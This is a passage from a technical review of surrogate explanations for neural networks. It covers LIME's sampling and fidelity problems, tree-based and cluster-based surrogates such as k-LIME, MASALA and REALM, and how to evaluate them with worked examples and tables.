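The line fits almost perfectly for w = 0.5 and poorly for w = 2. For w = 4, R² recovers to 0.71 because the curve rises overall, but the slope now has the wrong sign at the input the line is meant to explain. The line rises with x, whereas the output falls as x increases near 0. A surrogate can therefore have a respectable R² over a wide neighbourhood and still give a seriously misleading explanation.

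Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, found the same reversal with a real network. They trained it on the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points, and chose one input to explain. Then they drew 2,000 points from each of four circles around that input and fitted a linear classifier to the network's labels in each circle. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. Agreement with the network improved as the circle shrank, then levelled off.

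They describe the choice as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage. With less coverage, a surrogate of the same complexity can match the network more closely, or a simpler one can match it equally well. When they fitted trees of unlimited size to a network trained on circular classes, smaller regions needed simpler trees. On a diabetes dataset, linear surrogates for smaller regions tended to reach higher agreement with fewer features. But a perfect surrogate for a tiny region would probably be of little use, so they prefer wider coverage when two surrogates have equal complexity and fidelity.

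Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend looking at a range of radii instead of just one. In one experiment, they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh sample of 200 points, and plotted how the coefficients changed. This takes more work than a single fit, but it would have shown the change of sign in both examples.

### How LIME fits a surrogate

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is the best-known method for fitting local surrogates. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define its explanation of an input x as the simple model g that minimises

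L(h, g, π) + Ω(g)

where h is the target network, Ω measures the complexity of g, and π gives more weight to samples close to x. The usual loss is a weighted squared error:

L = Σ π(z) (h(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is a sample in the form the network receives, and z′ is the same sample in a form people can read. For a text, z′ might list which words are present. For an image, it might list which patches are visible. LIME then proceeds as follows:

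1. It perturbs the input many times by removing random words or greying out random patches.
2. It runs the network on every perturbed version and records the output.
3. It weights each version by π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from x and σ is the kernel width. With σ = 1, a sample at distance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 2 gets 0.02.
4. It selects at most K words or patches with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and fits their weights by least squares.

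The result is a short list of words or patches with a weight for each. In 2016, explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the network is highly non-linear even near x. They suggested estimating the surrogate's fidelity on the perturbed samples and showing the estimate to the user.

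The surrogate can also be wrong at x itself, because least squares minimises the average error over the neighbourhood. If a network computes x² and an analyst fits a line to inputs between 0 and 2, the line gives 1.33 at x = 1, where the network gives 1. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found that LIME systematically missed the network's output at the input it was explaining. Their method forces the surrogate to match the network there. In their example of a loan with an interest rate of 8%, a low debt ratio contributes −3 points and a short credit history +11, which add up to 8. LIME sometimes had a lower average error because it did not have to match the network at x, but for a borrower who asks about one particular loan, a match on that loan matters more.

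Koriche and colleagues also prove that a narrow neighbourhood makes average fidelity more informative. Take all the inputs to which an explanation with k yes-or-no features gives the same score as x. The network's outputs on those inputs may still differ from its output at x, and the average squared difference is at most

(1 + e⁻ˢ)ᵏ

times the surrogate's average squared error, where s controls how tightly the samples cluster around x. With five features and all inputs equally likely (s = 0), the factor is 32, so even a small average error guarantees little. At s = 3, where each feature differs from its value in x only about 5% of the time, the factor is 1.3.

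### Where the samples come from

For tabular data, LIME's default sampling is much less local than its name suggests. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) explain in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that LIME draws samples from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, whichever input it is explaining. Only the weights make the surrogate local, and their default kernel width is 0.75√n for n features.

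A short calculation shows how little these weights do. Suppose every feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the input is average in every respect. The squared distance to a typical sample is then about n, so the sample's weight is

exp(−n / 0.5625n) ≈ 0.17

for any number of features. With 100 features, about two-thirds of the samples have weights between 0.13 and 0.22. Only relative weights affect the fit, so LIME is then doing something close to fitting one line to the entire dataset.

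Laugel and colleagues saw this on the half-moons data with a random forest as the target. LIME's surrogates for three inputs in different places had boundaries with similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each input. The surrogates also matched the forest better over large regions than over small ones, although a local surrogate is meant to be most accurate close to its input.

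They instead search outwards from x until they find an input with a different label, then sample evenly around that point. This brings both labels into the sample, which sampling around x may not do. Across five datasets, the average local fidelity (1 is a perfect match) ranged from 0.64 to 0.89 for LIME and from 0.79 to 0.98 for the new method. Narrowing LIME's kernel raised its score from 0.89 to 0.96 on half-moons but by at most 0.03 on the other four datasets, even though Laugel and colleagues tuned the width for each one. A narrow kernel gives distant samples less weight but doesn't add nearby ones. Sampling at the boundary is also more useful to a refused applicant, because it shows what would change the decision. But if the boundary is far away, the surrogate may reveal little about how the network treats similar applicants.

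Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, compared three methods in a way that makes it possible to separate the effect of sampling from the effect of using a linear surrogate. LIME and LEMON both fit linear surrogates, but LEMON draws its samples from a ball around the input. Their own method, HF-LIME, samples like LEMON but fits a piecewise-linear surrogate. One of the models they approximated was a network with three hidden layers of 100 units. The table gives root-mean-square errors in the predicted probabilities on a wine dataset with 13 features.

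| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a surrogate that always output 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5. LIME's error is no lower than that at the default width, and far higher at a width of 4.0. LEMON also uses a linear surrogate, so most of LIME's error at 4.0 comes from where it samples. Using a nonlinear surrogate then reduces the error from 0.339 to 0.203. The test points came from the same kind of ball that LEMON and HF-LIME sample from, which favours both methods, but this ball is also the neighbourhood that the explanation is meant to describe.

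A narrower kernel can increase LIME's error. When LIME approximated a simple probabilistic classifier (naive Bayes) trained on data about liver patients, its error was 0.449 at a kernel width of 0.3 and 0.023 at a width of 4.0. This is probably because the classifier gives nearly the same output for most points far from the data, and a constant output is easy to match.

### LIMEtree and its guarantee of full fidelity

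LIME explains each class separately. If a network divides most of its probability among "tabby", "tiger cat" and "lynx", a user gets three linear models that may conflict. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, replace them with one multi-output regression tree. Each leaf holds a probability for each class, and one set of splits has to fit all the classes. For an image, each split tests whether a given segment is visible. One leaf might show that with the ears visible and the stripes greyed out, the network gives "tabby" 70% and "tiger cat" 10%. The probabilities for all three classes refer to the same altered image, so a user can compare them directly.

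Such a tree can reach full fidelity, but only in the limited sense that it can store the network's output for every on/off pattern of the image's segments. An image with d segments has 2ᵈ patterns. Once the analyst has decided what replaces a hidden segment, each pattern stands for exactly one image, and the network gives that image one output. A tree with a leaf for every pattern can therefore serve as a lookup table for any network, however complicated. This takes up to 256 leaves with 8 segments and more than a million with 20.

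The guarantee covers only the images that greying out can produce, not the same cat in dimmer light or facing the other way. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of visible patches can explain. For tabular data, the guarantee usually fails even for the samples. If "on" means an income between 20,000 and 30,000, then "off" includes both 5,000 and 500,000. The network may treat applicants with those two incomes differently, but they reach the same leaf and get the same output.

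### Neural decision trees for deeper networks

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses a more flexible surrogate than LIME's linear model. The method fits an ordinary decision tree to LIME's weighted samples, converts it into a small neural network with the same tests, softens the tests, and adjusts them by gradient descent to match the target network more closely. The target network had four hidden layers of 512, 256, 128 and 64 units. The table shows average R² on samples around each input. The table also includes GLIME, a variant of LIME that keeps the linear surrogate but builds the distance weighting into the sampling.

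| Dataset | Linear (LIME) | Linear (GLIME) | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.825 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.640 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.420 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.510 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.590 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.465 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.907 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
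| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural decision tree beats LIME's linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets and the ordinary tree on all eight. On California housing, its gain over the linear surrogate is very large. But GLIME, which also uses a linear surrogate, beats the neural decision tree on breast cancer and Ames housing and comes close on diabetes and forest cover. The paper calls the choice of surrogate the most critical factor for high fidelity. Its results suggest that sampling matters about as much on several datasets, unless GLIME's score comes from using tighter neighbourhoods, which are easier to fit.

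A second experiment varied the depth of the target network on five datasets. The linear surrogate deteriorated fastest as layers were added, and its R² often fell below 0.2 with three or more hidden layers. The neural decision tree deteriorated least. Depth alone can't explain the poor fits, though, because all the networks in the table have four hidden layers, yet the linear surrogate never scores below 0.24 on them and twice scores above 0.86. A deep network may still have learned a nearly linear function around most inputs.

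It is doubtful that people can still read the winning surrogate, although the paper argues that they can trace a path from the root to a leaf, as in any tree. Each softened test outputs tanh(γ(x − t)), where x is the feature, t the threshold and γ the sharpness. The tree clearly selects one branch when this value is near 1 or −1 and blends the two when it is near 0. With γ set to 1, as in the experiments, and features ranging from 0 to 1, as in the paper's definition, the value stays between −0.76 and 0.76, and a feature 0.1 above its threshold gives only 0.10. Unless training sharpens the tests considerably, many leaves contribute to every output of the tree, and the most likely path leaves out much of the calculation.

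The alternative is to give the user a list of feature weights, which the paper defines as the surrogate's slope in each feature at x. These weights are easy to read, but they are a linear approximation of the neural decision tree. The R² of 0.960 on California housing is for the tree itself, so it is not evidence that the weights predict the network any better than another linear model would.

Explanations from neural decision trees also vary more between runs than those from LIME's linear surrogate. On Digits, repeated explanations of the same input had an average similarity of 0.816 for the trees and 0.980 for the linear surrogate, where 1 means identical directions. The paper suggests that this variation raises the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but a user who receives only one explanation does not benefit from this. Stable explanations can still be unfaithful. On California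 housing, the linear surrogate scored 0.999 for stability but 0.297 for fidelity.

### How far a local explanation holds

A bank that relies on local surrogates needs many of them. If each one is valid for 0.1% of applicants, for example, covering everyone takes at least 1,000, and more if they overlap. Some methods, such as MASALA, reduce the number by using one surrogate for each cluster of similar inputs. LIME fits a new surrogate for every input and doesn't indicate where each one stops being valid.

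Finding that limit is easy with one feature. In the example of x³ − 3x, the line with slope −3 differs from the network by x³, so it stays within 0.1 as long as x is between about −0.46 and 0.46. Finding the limit becomes very hard with many features. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) looks for the largest box around an input in which the surrogate stays within a chosen tolerance of the model. A box gives a range for every feature, so a user can easily check whether another case falls inside it. The paper proves that even approximating the largest box can require on the order of C(D, D/2) queries for D features. That is 252 queries for 10 features, about 185,000 for 20 and 155 million for 30.

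Their practical method looks for a large box, though not necessarily the largest. It starts with one feature at a time, combines the ranges step by step, and tests each candidate box on random inputs. If the surrogate is within the tolerance on 459 inputs in a row, a single test gives 99% confidence that it holds in at least 99% of the box. This improves on an explanation with no stated limits, but the boxes can be tiny. A box that spans half the range of each of 20 features fills less than a millionth of the input space.

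Small regions also make it hard for outsiders to check a bank's explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies auditors who can see only decisions and their explanations. It proves that detecting false explanations can take an impractically large number of queries when there are many features, and that the size of the region each explanation covers is a key factor. If an explanation applies to one applicant in a million, an auditor has to examine about a million others to find one who could contradict it.

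## Grouping inputs into clusters and fitting a simple model in each

A bank that uses local surrogates needs far fewer of them if it groups its applicants and fits one simple model to each group. Each group is called a regime, and the regimes and their models together form a global surrogate. How well this surrogate matches the target network depends heavily on how the bank chooses the groups.

Two clusters can exactly match a slanted boundary that single-feature trees cannot. For example, two features vary evenly over the unit square, and a network outputs "yes" when x₁ + x₂ is above 1. With centroids at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75), the points nearer to the second centroid are exactly those for which the network outputs "yes".

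Ordinary k-means will usually choose other clusters, because it minimizes only the squared distances between points and their centroids. If the clusters are the two triangles on either side of the diagonal, the best centroids are (⅓, ⅓) and (⅔, ⅔), and the mean squared distance is 0.111. A vertical cut at x₁ = 0.5 or a horizontal cut at x₂ = 0.5 reduces it to 0.104. With the vertical cut, the network outputs "no" for 75% of the points on the left and "yes" for 75% of those on the right. If the surrogate gives each point its cluster's majority label, it agrees with the network on only 75% of points.

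Fitting a linear model in each cluster removes some of the error. Suppose the network has a single hidden unit and outputs max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0), which is flat up to the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 1 and slopes upwards beyond it. The table shows how well least-squares linear models match this network when different methods form the two groups.

| What forms the groups | Boundary between them | R² with the network |
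|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one linear model) | none | 0.75 |
| k-means on the inputs | x₁ = 0.5 | 0.92 |
| k-means on the hidden unit's value | x₁ + x₂ ≈ 1.28 | 0.96 |
| Whether the hidden unit is on or off | x₁ + x₂ = 1 | 1 |

Clustering inputs by the hidden unit's value gives a boundary with the right direction but in the wrong place. Half the inputs give the value 0, and k-means puts small positive values in the same cluster as the zeros because they are close to 0. Only grouping inputs by whether the unit is on or off puts the boundary where the network's slope changes.

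### Clustering the inputs alone

The most direct version of the idea is k-LIME, part of H2O.ai's product Driverless AI. According to the product's documentation, *Interpreting a Model*, k-means first divides the training data into clusters. The software then fits a linear model to the target's predictions in each cluster, and one more to its predictions on all the data. To choose the number of clusters, it compares how well the surrogate's predictions match the target's, measured by R². The target therefore influences the number of clusters, but not where k-means puts them.

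*MLI for Regular (Non-Time-Series) Experiments* describes a later version in which k-means uses only features selected by a random-forest surrogate of the target. This stops irrelevant features from distorting the clusters. It would not help on the unit square, where both features matter equally and the problem is the direction of the cut.

*DLIME* (2019) uses hierarchical clustering, which starts with every input in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the most similar clusters. To explain a new input, it finds the input's nearest neighbours, picks the cluster that most of them belong to, and fits a linear regression to that cluster. The procedure is deterministic, so unlike LIME, it always gives the same explanation for the same input. But the clusters still depend only on distances between inputs.

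LIME-SUP replaces the clusters with a small tree that chooses its splits based on the target's behaviour, much like the model-based trees that Herbinger and colleagues compared. *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)* (2018) compares it with three versions of k-LIME, using eight regions for each method. On test data, the R² between surrogate and target was 0.62 to 0.68 for k-LIME and 0.83 for both versions of LIME-SUP, which therefore left little more than half the error of the best k-LIME version. LIME-SUP also matched the target more closely inside each of k-LIME's own clusters, so its advantage did not come from a few favourable regions.

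### Clustering by trends in the output

*MASALA* (Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) groups inputs by finding ranges in which the target's output follows a straight line. Taking one feature at a time, it plots the target's predictions against the feature and estimates the local slope around each point. It then groups points with similar slopes, feature values and numbers of neighbours. Finally, it merges groups that are too sparse or too narrow, which also determines the number of groups.

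To explain an input, MASALA collects the training inputs that are in the same group as it on every feature and fits a linear regression to the target's predictions for them.

Anwar and colleagues tested this on a boosted-tree model that predicts the remaining life of aircraft engines and on a recurrent network that predicts the air temperature at Heathrow Airport. They compared MASALA with LIME and with CHILLI, a variant of LIME whose samples follow the training data near the input. In the table, error is the average gap between surrogate and target at the input being explained. Consistency is 1 if repeated explanations of the same input are identical.

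| Method (kernel width) | Engine life: error | Engine life: consistency | Temperature: error | Temperature: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (0.1) | 70.84 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| LIME (1.0) | 66.95 | 0.73 | 4.66 | 0.94 |
| CHILLI (0.01) | 67.21 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| CHILLI (1.0) | 60.53 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| MASALA | 35.94 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

MASALA has by far the lowest error on engine life, where the target is not a neural network. On the neural network, narrow versions of LIME and CHILLI have almost no error. This is weak evidence that they explain the network well, because the test compares outputs only at the input being explained. A constant equal to the target's output there would also have zero error, without explaining anything. LIME's low consistency at the same width suggests that its slopes are mostly noise. MASALA is perfectly consistent because it uses no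 random sampling.

Because MASALA looks at features one at a time, each regime is a box, and it can follow a slanted boundary no better than a tree that splits on one feature at a time. It can also miss interactions between features. For example, if a network computes (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) on the unit square, its average output is flat along each feature, so the plots don't show where to divide.

The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of features. The temperature data have nine features, so three groups per feature would make 3⁹ = 19,683 boxes, more than the roughly 14,400 observations in the training set. Many boxes would be empty because weather features are related, but others would hold too few observations for a reliable regression with nine slopes.

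### Choosing a few local models that cover everyone

Another approach reverses the order by first fitting a local surrogate to every input, then keeping the few that work for the most inputs. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, noticed that a local model fitted to one input often works nearly as well for many others. Their procedure accepts local models from LIME and several other methods. It counts an input as covered if the output of at least one chosen model is within a tolerance ε of the target's output. The aim is to choose the k models that together cover the most inputs.

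Finding the best k models is NP-hard, so the procedure is greedy and keeps adding the model that covers the most new inputs. Suppose there are six inputs and three local models. Model A covers inputs 1 to 4, B covers 1, 2 and 5, and C covers 3, 4 and 6. With k = 2, the greedy procedure starts with A and ends up covering five inputs, although B and C together cover all six. A classic theorem guarantees that the greedy choice reaches at least

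1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ

of the best possible coverage. This is 75% for two models, 67% for five and never less than 63%. Seppäläinen and colleagues found that the greedy results were usually close to the best possible. They also offer versions that minimise the average error, or balance it against coverage.

They report that five local models are enough to emulate the target faithfully on many problems. However, the coverage score gives the surrogate an advantage it would not have in practice, because it matches each input with whichever local model comes closest to the target's output, and making that choice requires running the target first.

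A set of local models is a usable surrogate only if it comes with a rule that picks a model from the input's features, and the fidelity score should include that rule's mistakes. For example, if a network outputs probabilities, the ten constants 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 cover every possible input with a tolerance of 0.05. But they contain no information about any feature, since all the information is in how inputs are assigned to them.

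### Clustering what the network computes inside

A network's hidden layers show more directly how it treats its inputs. Mehdiyev and Fettke (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Process Mining*, clustered the values of the last hidden layer. They object that k-LIME groups cases that look alike in the data, even if the network processes them differently.

Mehdiyev and Fettke's network predicts which IT incidents staff at Volvo will pass on to specialists even though the front-line service desk could have solved them. They ran the validation cases through the network and used k-means to group the cases into 27 clusters by the network's last-layer values. In each cluster they fitted a decision tree to the network's scores, using the original features so that process experts could read the tree.

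For one incident in cluster 7, the network's score was 0.290 and the tree's was 0.267. Both are far below 0.9119, and any score under that threshold predicts that staff will pass the incident on. The tree's rule has four conditions, including medium impact and less than 376 seconds since the previous event. The R² between the tree and the network in this cluster was 0.908.

That is a good match for a short rule, but it describes only one of the 27 clusters. Mehdiyev and Fettke split their data into only a training set and a validation set, and fitted the trees to the validation set. The R² therefore seems to come from the same cases that the tree was fitted to, which tends to make it too high. The expert also learns from their explanation which rule applies in cluster 7, but not why the incident belongs there, because the cluster depends on hidden values that have no plain meaning.

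MLM and SEE-Net use more of the network. According to *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026), both methods cluster the hidden values of each layer separately and then combine the results. With five clusters in each of two layers, an input belongs to one of up to 25 combinations, and each combination gets its own linear model. A version of MLM called MLM-EPIC merges the combinations into larger groups. SEE-Net first converts the network into a different architecture, which can increase the computation needed for training.

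Cheng and colleagues object that these methods can separate inputs even when the network applies the same linear formula to them. This happened on the unit square, where the network applies one formula to all inputs with sums above 1. K-means on the hidden value put the boundary at a sum of 1.28, so it grouped inputs with sums between 1 and 1.28 with those below 1.

### How REALM forms its regimes

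REALM clusters activation patterns instead. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each activation cell, and clustering the patterns merges whole cells without splitting any. A deep network has too many cells for this to be practical, so Cheng and colleagues first copy it into a simpler network.

The copy is a student network with one wide hidden layer, which has 256 units for tabular data and 512 for images. Its training loss is weighted 70% towards matching the target network's outputs and 30% towards matching the true labels. One layer produces far fewer cells than several layers of similar width, but 256 units could still produce about 4 × 10¹⁴ cells for a dataset with eight features, so nearly every input might have its own cell.

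REALM then groups similar patterns into K regimes. Each regime k has a centroid μₖ, a list with one number per hidden unit. If sⱼ is 1 when unit j is on and 0 when it is off, the distance from an input to the centroid is

Dₖ = (1/n) Σ [1 + (ω − 1)sⱼ] (sⱼ − μₖⱼ)²

where the sum runs over the n hidden units. The factor ω, which is 2 on most datasets, gives more weight to mismatches on units that are on. An input belongs to every regime to some degree, in proportion to exp(−βDₖ), and β rises during training so that the assignment becomes more and more one-sided.

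Suppose the student has four units and an applicant switches on only the first two. One regime's centroid is (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) and another's is (0.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1). With ω = 2, the applicant's distances from them are 0.0375 and 0.45. The applicant belongs 60% to the nearer regime at β = 1 and 98% at β = 10.

REALM fits a linear model of the features in each regime. Its prediction is the average of these models' outputs, weighted by how much the input belongs to each regime. When an input belongs almost entirely to one regime, that regime's linear model accounts for almost the whole prediction.

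REALM also adds a step missing from the incident explanations. It trains a separate linear classifier, the explanatory gate, to predict an input's regime from its features. The gate's coefficients might show that high income and low debt favour regime 3 over regime 7. In the basic version, the activation patterns still determine each input's regime, and the gate only explains the assignments.

The distance counts every hidden unit equally, even one whose outgoing weight is close to zero. Switching such a unit changes the pattern but hardly changes the output, so two inputs with almost the same formula can be far apart. Grouping inputs by their formulas would avoid this. *Covariate-Guided Clusterwise Linear Regression for Generalization to Unseen Data* (2026) does this for ordinary data. A helper network predicts a list of coefficients for each input, and the method assigns the input to the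 nearest of K linear models. It recovers artificial piecewise-linear surfaces exactly. Fitting it to a target network's outputs instead of data would make it a surrogate.

### REALM's accuracy on six datasets

Cheng and colleagues tested REALM on three tabular datasets and three image datasets. The target networks for the tabular data had two hidden layers, of 256 and 64 units. The figures below for bike rentals and house prices are root-mean-square errors against the true values, so lower is better. The figures for forest cover are AUC, the chance that a model scores a random member of a class above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

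| Model | Bike rentals (error) | California house prices (error) | Forest cover (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear model | 203.5 | 0.830 | 0.937 |
| SEE-Net | 263.0 | 3.893 | 0.924 |
| MLM, before merging | 875.5 | 0.651 | 0.816 |
| REALM | 142.3 | 0.608 | 0.963 |
| REALM's one-layer student | 90.4 | 0.525 | 0.991 |
| Target network | 89.5 | 0.515 | 0.995 |

REALM closes 54% of the accuracy gap between a single linear model and the target network on bike rentals, 70% on house prices and 45% on forest cover. The student is nearly as accurate as the target, so almost all of the remaining gap comes from replacing the student with regimes.

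Most of the comparison with earlier methods is poor evidence about which internal quantity to cluster, because the earlier methods' training seems to have failed. A mixture of linear models should do at least as well as one linear model, yet SEE-Net does worse on all three tables and MLM does worse on two. MLM's error on bike rentals also varied enormously between runs, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to instability in their set-up. The only informative comparison is on house prices, where MLM works properly and REALM's error is about 7% lower. Li is an author of both earlier methods, which makes carelessness with the baselines less likely.

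REALM beat SEE-Net on all three image collections (MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and flower photographs). It nearly matched the target network on MNIST. On the flower photographs, the student scored higher than the target, and REALM kept part of that gain.

The regimes often correspond to something people can see. One regime contains strongly slanted digits, and another contains thin upright ones. In the CIFAR-10 photographs, one regime contains close-ups of dogs' heads and another contains dogs seen from the side. The linear models are harder to read. Their inputs are features learned by the student's convolutional layer. For the digits there are 2,304 of these features, and the model for the largest regime uses nearly all of them.

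The tables raise a similar problem, because REALM used 50 regimes for bike rentals and 150 for house prices. Each house-price regime has a linear model with eight coefficients and a constant, so the 150 models contain 1,350 numbers. Cheng and colleagues added a penalty that pushes coefficients to zero, but the model for the largest house-price regime used all eight features. A person can read the one model that applies to a given house, but would have to read all 150 to understand the whole surrogate.

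The regimes can reveal that an input's effect changes direction. In one house-price regime, the coefficient for the age of the houses is +0.74, and in another it is −0.33. A single linear model would blend the two effects into one number. However, these coefficients come from a single run. Cheng and colleagues show that REALM's accuracy is similar across five runs, but they don't show that the same regimes and coefficients reappear, so the sign change may reflect the random start of the clustering as much as the network.

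### Whether REALM agrees with its target network

These scores compare REALM's outputs with the true labels. Cheng and colleagues do not report fidelity, meaning how closely REALM's outputs match the target network's. REALM fits its linear models mainly to the true labels. The target network influences REALM through the student, whose patterns define the regimes. In the tabular datasets, REALM also adds invented inputs to small regimes and labels them with the target's output.

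Those invented inputs may matter a good deal for house prices. With about 13,200 training cases and 150 regimes, the average regime has 88 real cases, fewer than the minimum of 100 that Cheng and colleagues set. But the invented cases lie close to the middle of their regime, so they add little information about how the target's output changes across it.

The models' accuracies put only loose bounds on fidelity. The root-mean-square difference between two models' outputs is at least the difference between their root-mean-square errors and at most the sum of those errors. REALM and the target could therefore differ by anywhere from 53 to 232 rentals an hour on bike rentals, and from about $9,000 to $112,000 on house prices. On the flower photographs, the student is more accurate than its target, so the two must disagree on some photographs.

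REALM is therefore better evidence for replacing a network than for explaining one, since its coefficients may not describe how the target reaches its predictions. With a small change, REALM would be a surrogate in the strict sense. It would need to fit its linear models to the target's outputs on the training inputs, then report R² or label agreement with the target on new inputs.

### Which parts of REALM do the work

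Cheng and colleagues tested whether the linear models, rather than the assignment to regimes, produce most of REALM's accuracy. They replaced each linear model with a constant, either the average outcome in the regime or the share of each class. Performance fell on all six datasets, and results varied more between runs on four of them. The linear models therefore improve on the regimes alone, although the test does not show how much of the accuracy the regimes provide.

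A second experiment used the explanatory gate to assign inputs to regimes and refitted the linear models to those assignments. This version, REALM-EG, is easier to explain because both of its steps are linear in the features. It performed 1.6% worse on the flower photographs, almost the same on three datasets, and slightly better on bike rentals and house prices.

The house-price result is surprising because the gate predicted the regimes poorly there, with an AUC of 0.738 compared with 0.974 or more on the other datasets. If regimes that differ substantially from the activation-based ones work just as well, the activation patterns are not essential to REALM's accuracy on this dataset. Many reasonable partitions into 150 groups might work equally well. The experiment again measured accuracy on true labels, so it does not show whether the activation patterns matter for fidelity.

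The gate can also pick the right regime less often than a high AUC suggests. AUC measures how often the gate scores a member of a regime above a non-member. With dozens of regimes, an input's true regime can score far above average and still rank second or third.

### The number of regimes

More regimes let the surrogate follow the network more closely, but they leave less data for each linear model and put more inputs close to a border. Cheng and colleagues analyse this in a simplified setting, where the true regimes are known and the regime with the highest linear score wins. Let m be the winning regime's lead over its nearest competitor, σ the size of random noise in the features, and B the maximum length of a regime's list of weights. The probability that noise moves the input into another regime is at most

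exp(−½ (m/(2σB) − √(2 ln(K − 1)))²)

as long as the difference in brackets is positive. Otherwise the formula guarantees nothing. If m/(2σB) is 5, the limit is 0.4% for 5 regimes, 9% for 50 and 22% for 200. These are worst-case limits, and the calculation holds the lead m fixed. In practice, a finer partition would probably also shrink the lead, which makes stability worse than the formula alone suggests.

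If a bank used these clusters to explain its network's scores, two nearly identical applicants on opposite sides of a cluster border would get explanations from different linear models. Their scores might still be close, because the network's output is continuous across the border, but the listed reasons could be completely different.

Cheng and colleagues varied the number of regimes, K, between 5 and 200. On house prices and forest cover, accuracy kept improving up to 200 regimes, but they settled on 150 and 30 respectively, partly to keep the surrogate readable. On bike rentals, 10 regimes gave the lowest average error, 134.7, compared with 142.3 for the 50 regimes in the main results. The standard deviation between runs at 10 regimes was 14, so the difference may be chance, but a surrogate with a fifth as many models is easier to read. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell steadily as K grew, and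 it fell even more on the flower photographs. The digits were easy enough that any K worked.

The amount of training data per regime explains part of this pattern. The forest-cover training set has about 372,000 cases, so 200 regimes leave nearly 1,900 for each. The flower set has only about 2,600 photographs, so ten regimes leave about 260 for each linear model, fewer than its 384 features. The best K for fidelity could be higher than the best K for accuracy, because the target model can label extra inputs to give each regime more training data.

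### Similar groups against random ones

Choosing groups carefully is useful only if it gives better results than choosing them carelessly. Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, made this comparison for a random forest of 500 trees rather than a neural network. They divided the forest's trees, rather than the inputs, into up to ten groups. For each group they built one new tree using splits from the forest, and they averaged the new trees' predictions to form the surrogate.

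They grouped the trees in three ways: by which features the trees split on, by how similar their predictions were, and at random. In simulations, surrogates from groups of similar trees generally matched the forest more closely than those from random groups. This was often true on real datasets too, with clear differences on four, including Boston house prices. On others, such as diamond prices, the advantage was small once there were many groups. Neither measure of similarity was consistently better.

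The gains in accuracy were smaller and less consistent, and similar groups did not reliably give more stable predictions on real data. If grouping can improve fidelity without improving accuracy much, accuracy on true labels is a poor way to compare grouping methods, which matters when interpreting REALM's results.

Much of the improvement with more groups came from averaging more trees. Even trees picked at random from the forest did almost as well as carefully selected ones when the surrogate contained enough of them. Kronziel and colleagues also note that their random groups were about equal in size while the similar groups were not, so size may explain part of the difference between them.

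These results only partly apply to clusters of inputs, because averaging several trees cancels out some of their errors, whereas a surrogate with regimes mostly uses one model at a time. Random groups of inputs would also be too weak a control, because each group would be a small sample of the whole dataset. The linear models fitted to them would all be much the same, and on the unit square the R² would stay near 0.75.

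A stricter control would pick K training inputs at random as centroids, assign every other input to the nearest one, and fit the same linear models to the target's outputs. These groups would be compact but contain no information about the network. Cheng and colleagues did not include such a control, so their experiments cannot show how much REALM gains from clustering activation patterns rather than from dividing the inputs into many small neighbourhoods.

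## Replacing a network's internal states with clusters

In REALM, the clusters only decide which linear model handles an input. A simpler kind of surrogate drops the linear models and computes its output from the clusters alone. Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, built such surrogates for image classifiers, using several layers of the target network at once. They treated each chosen layer as follows:

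1. They ran the training images through the network and recorded the layer's activations.
2. They trained an autoencoder on these activations. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses its input into a short list of numbers (here 20), and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from that list.
3. They placed 15 centroids among the compressed lists, then adjusted the encoder and the centroids together.
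4. They counted how often each class occurred in each cluster.

A new image belongs to every cluster with some probability, which is higher the closer its compressed activations lie to the centroid. The layer's prediction is

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|zₖ) p(zₖ|x)

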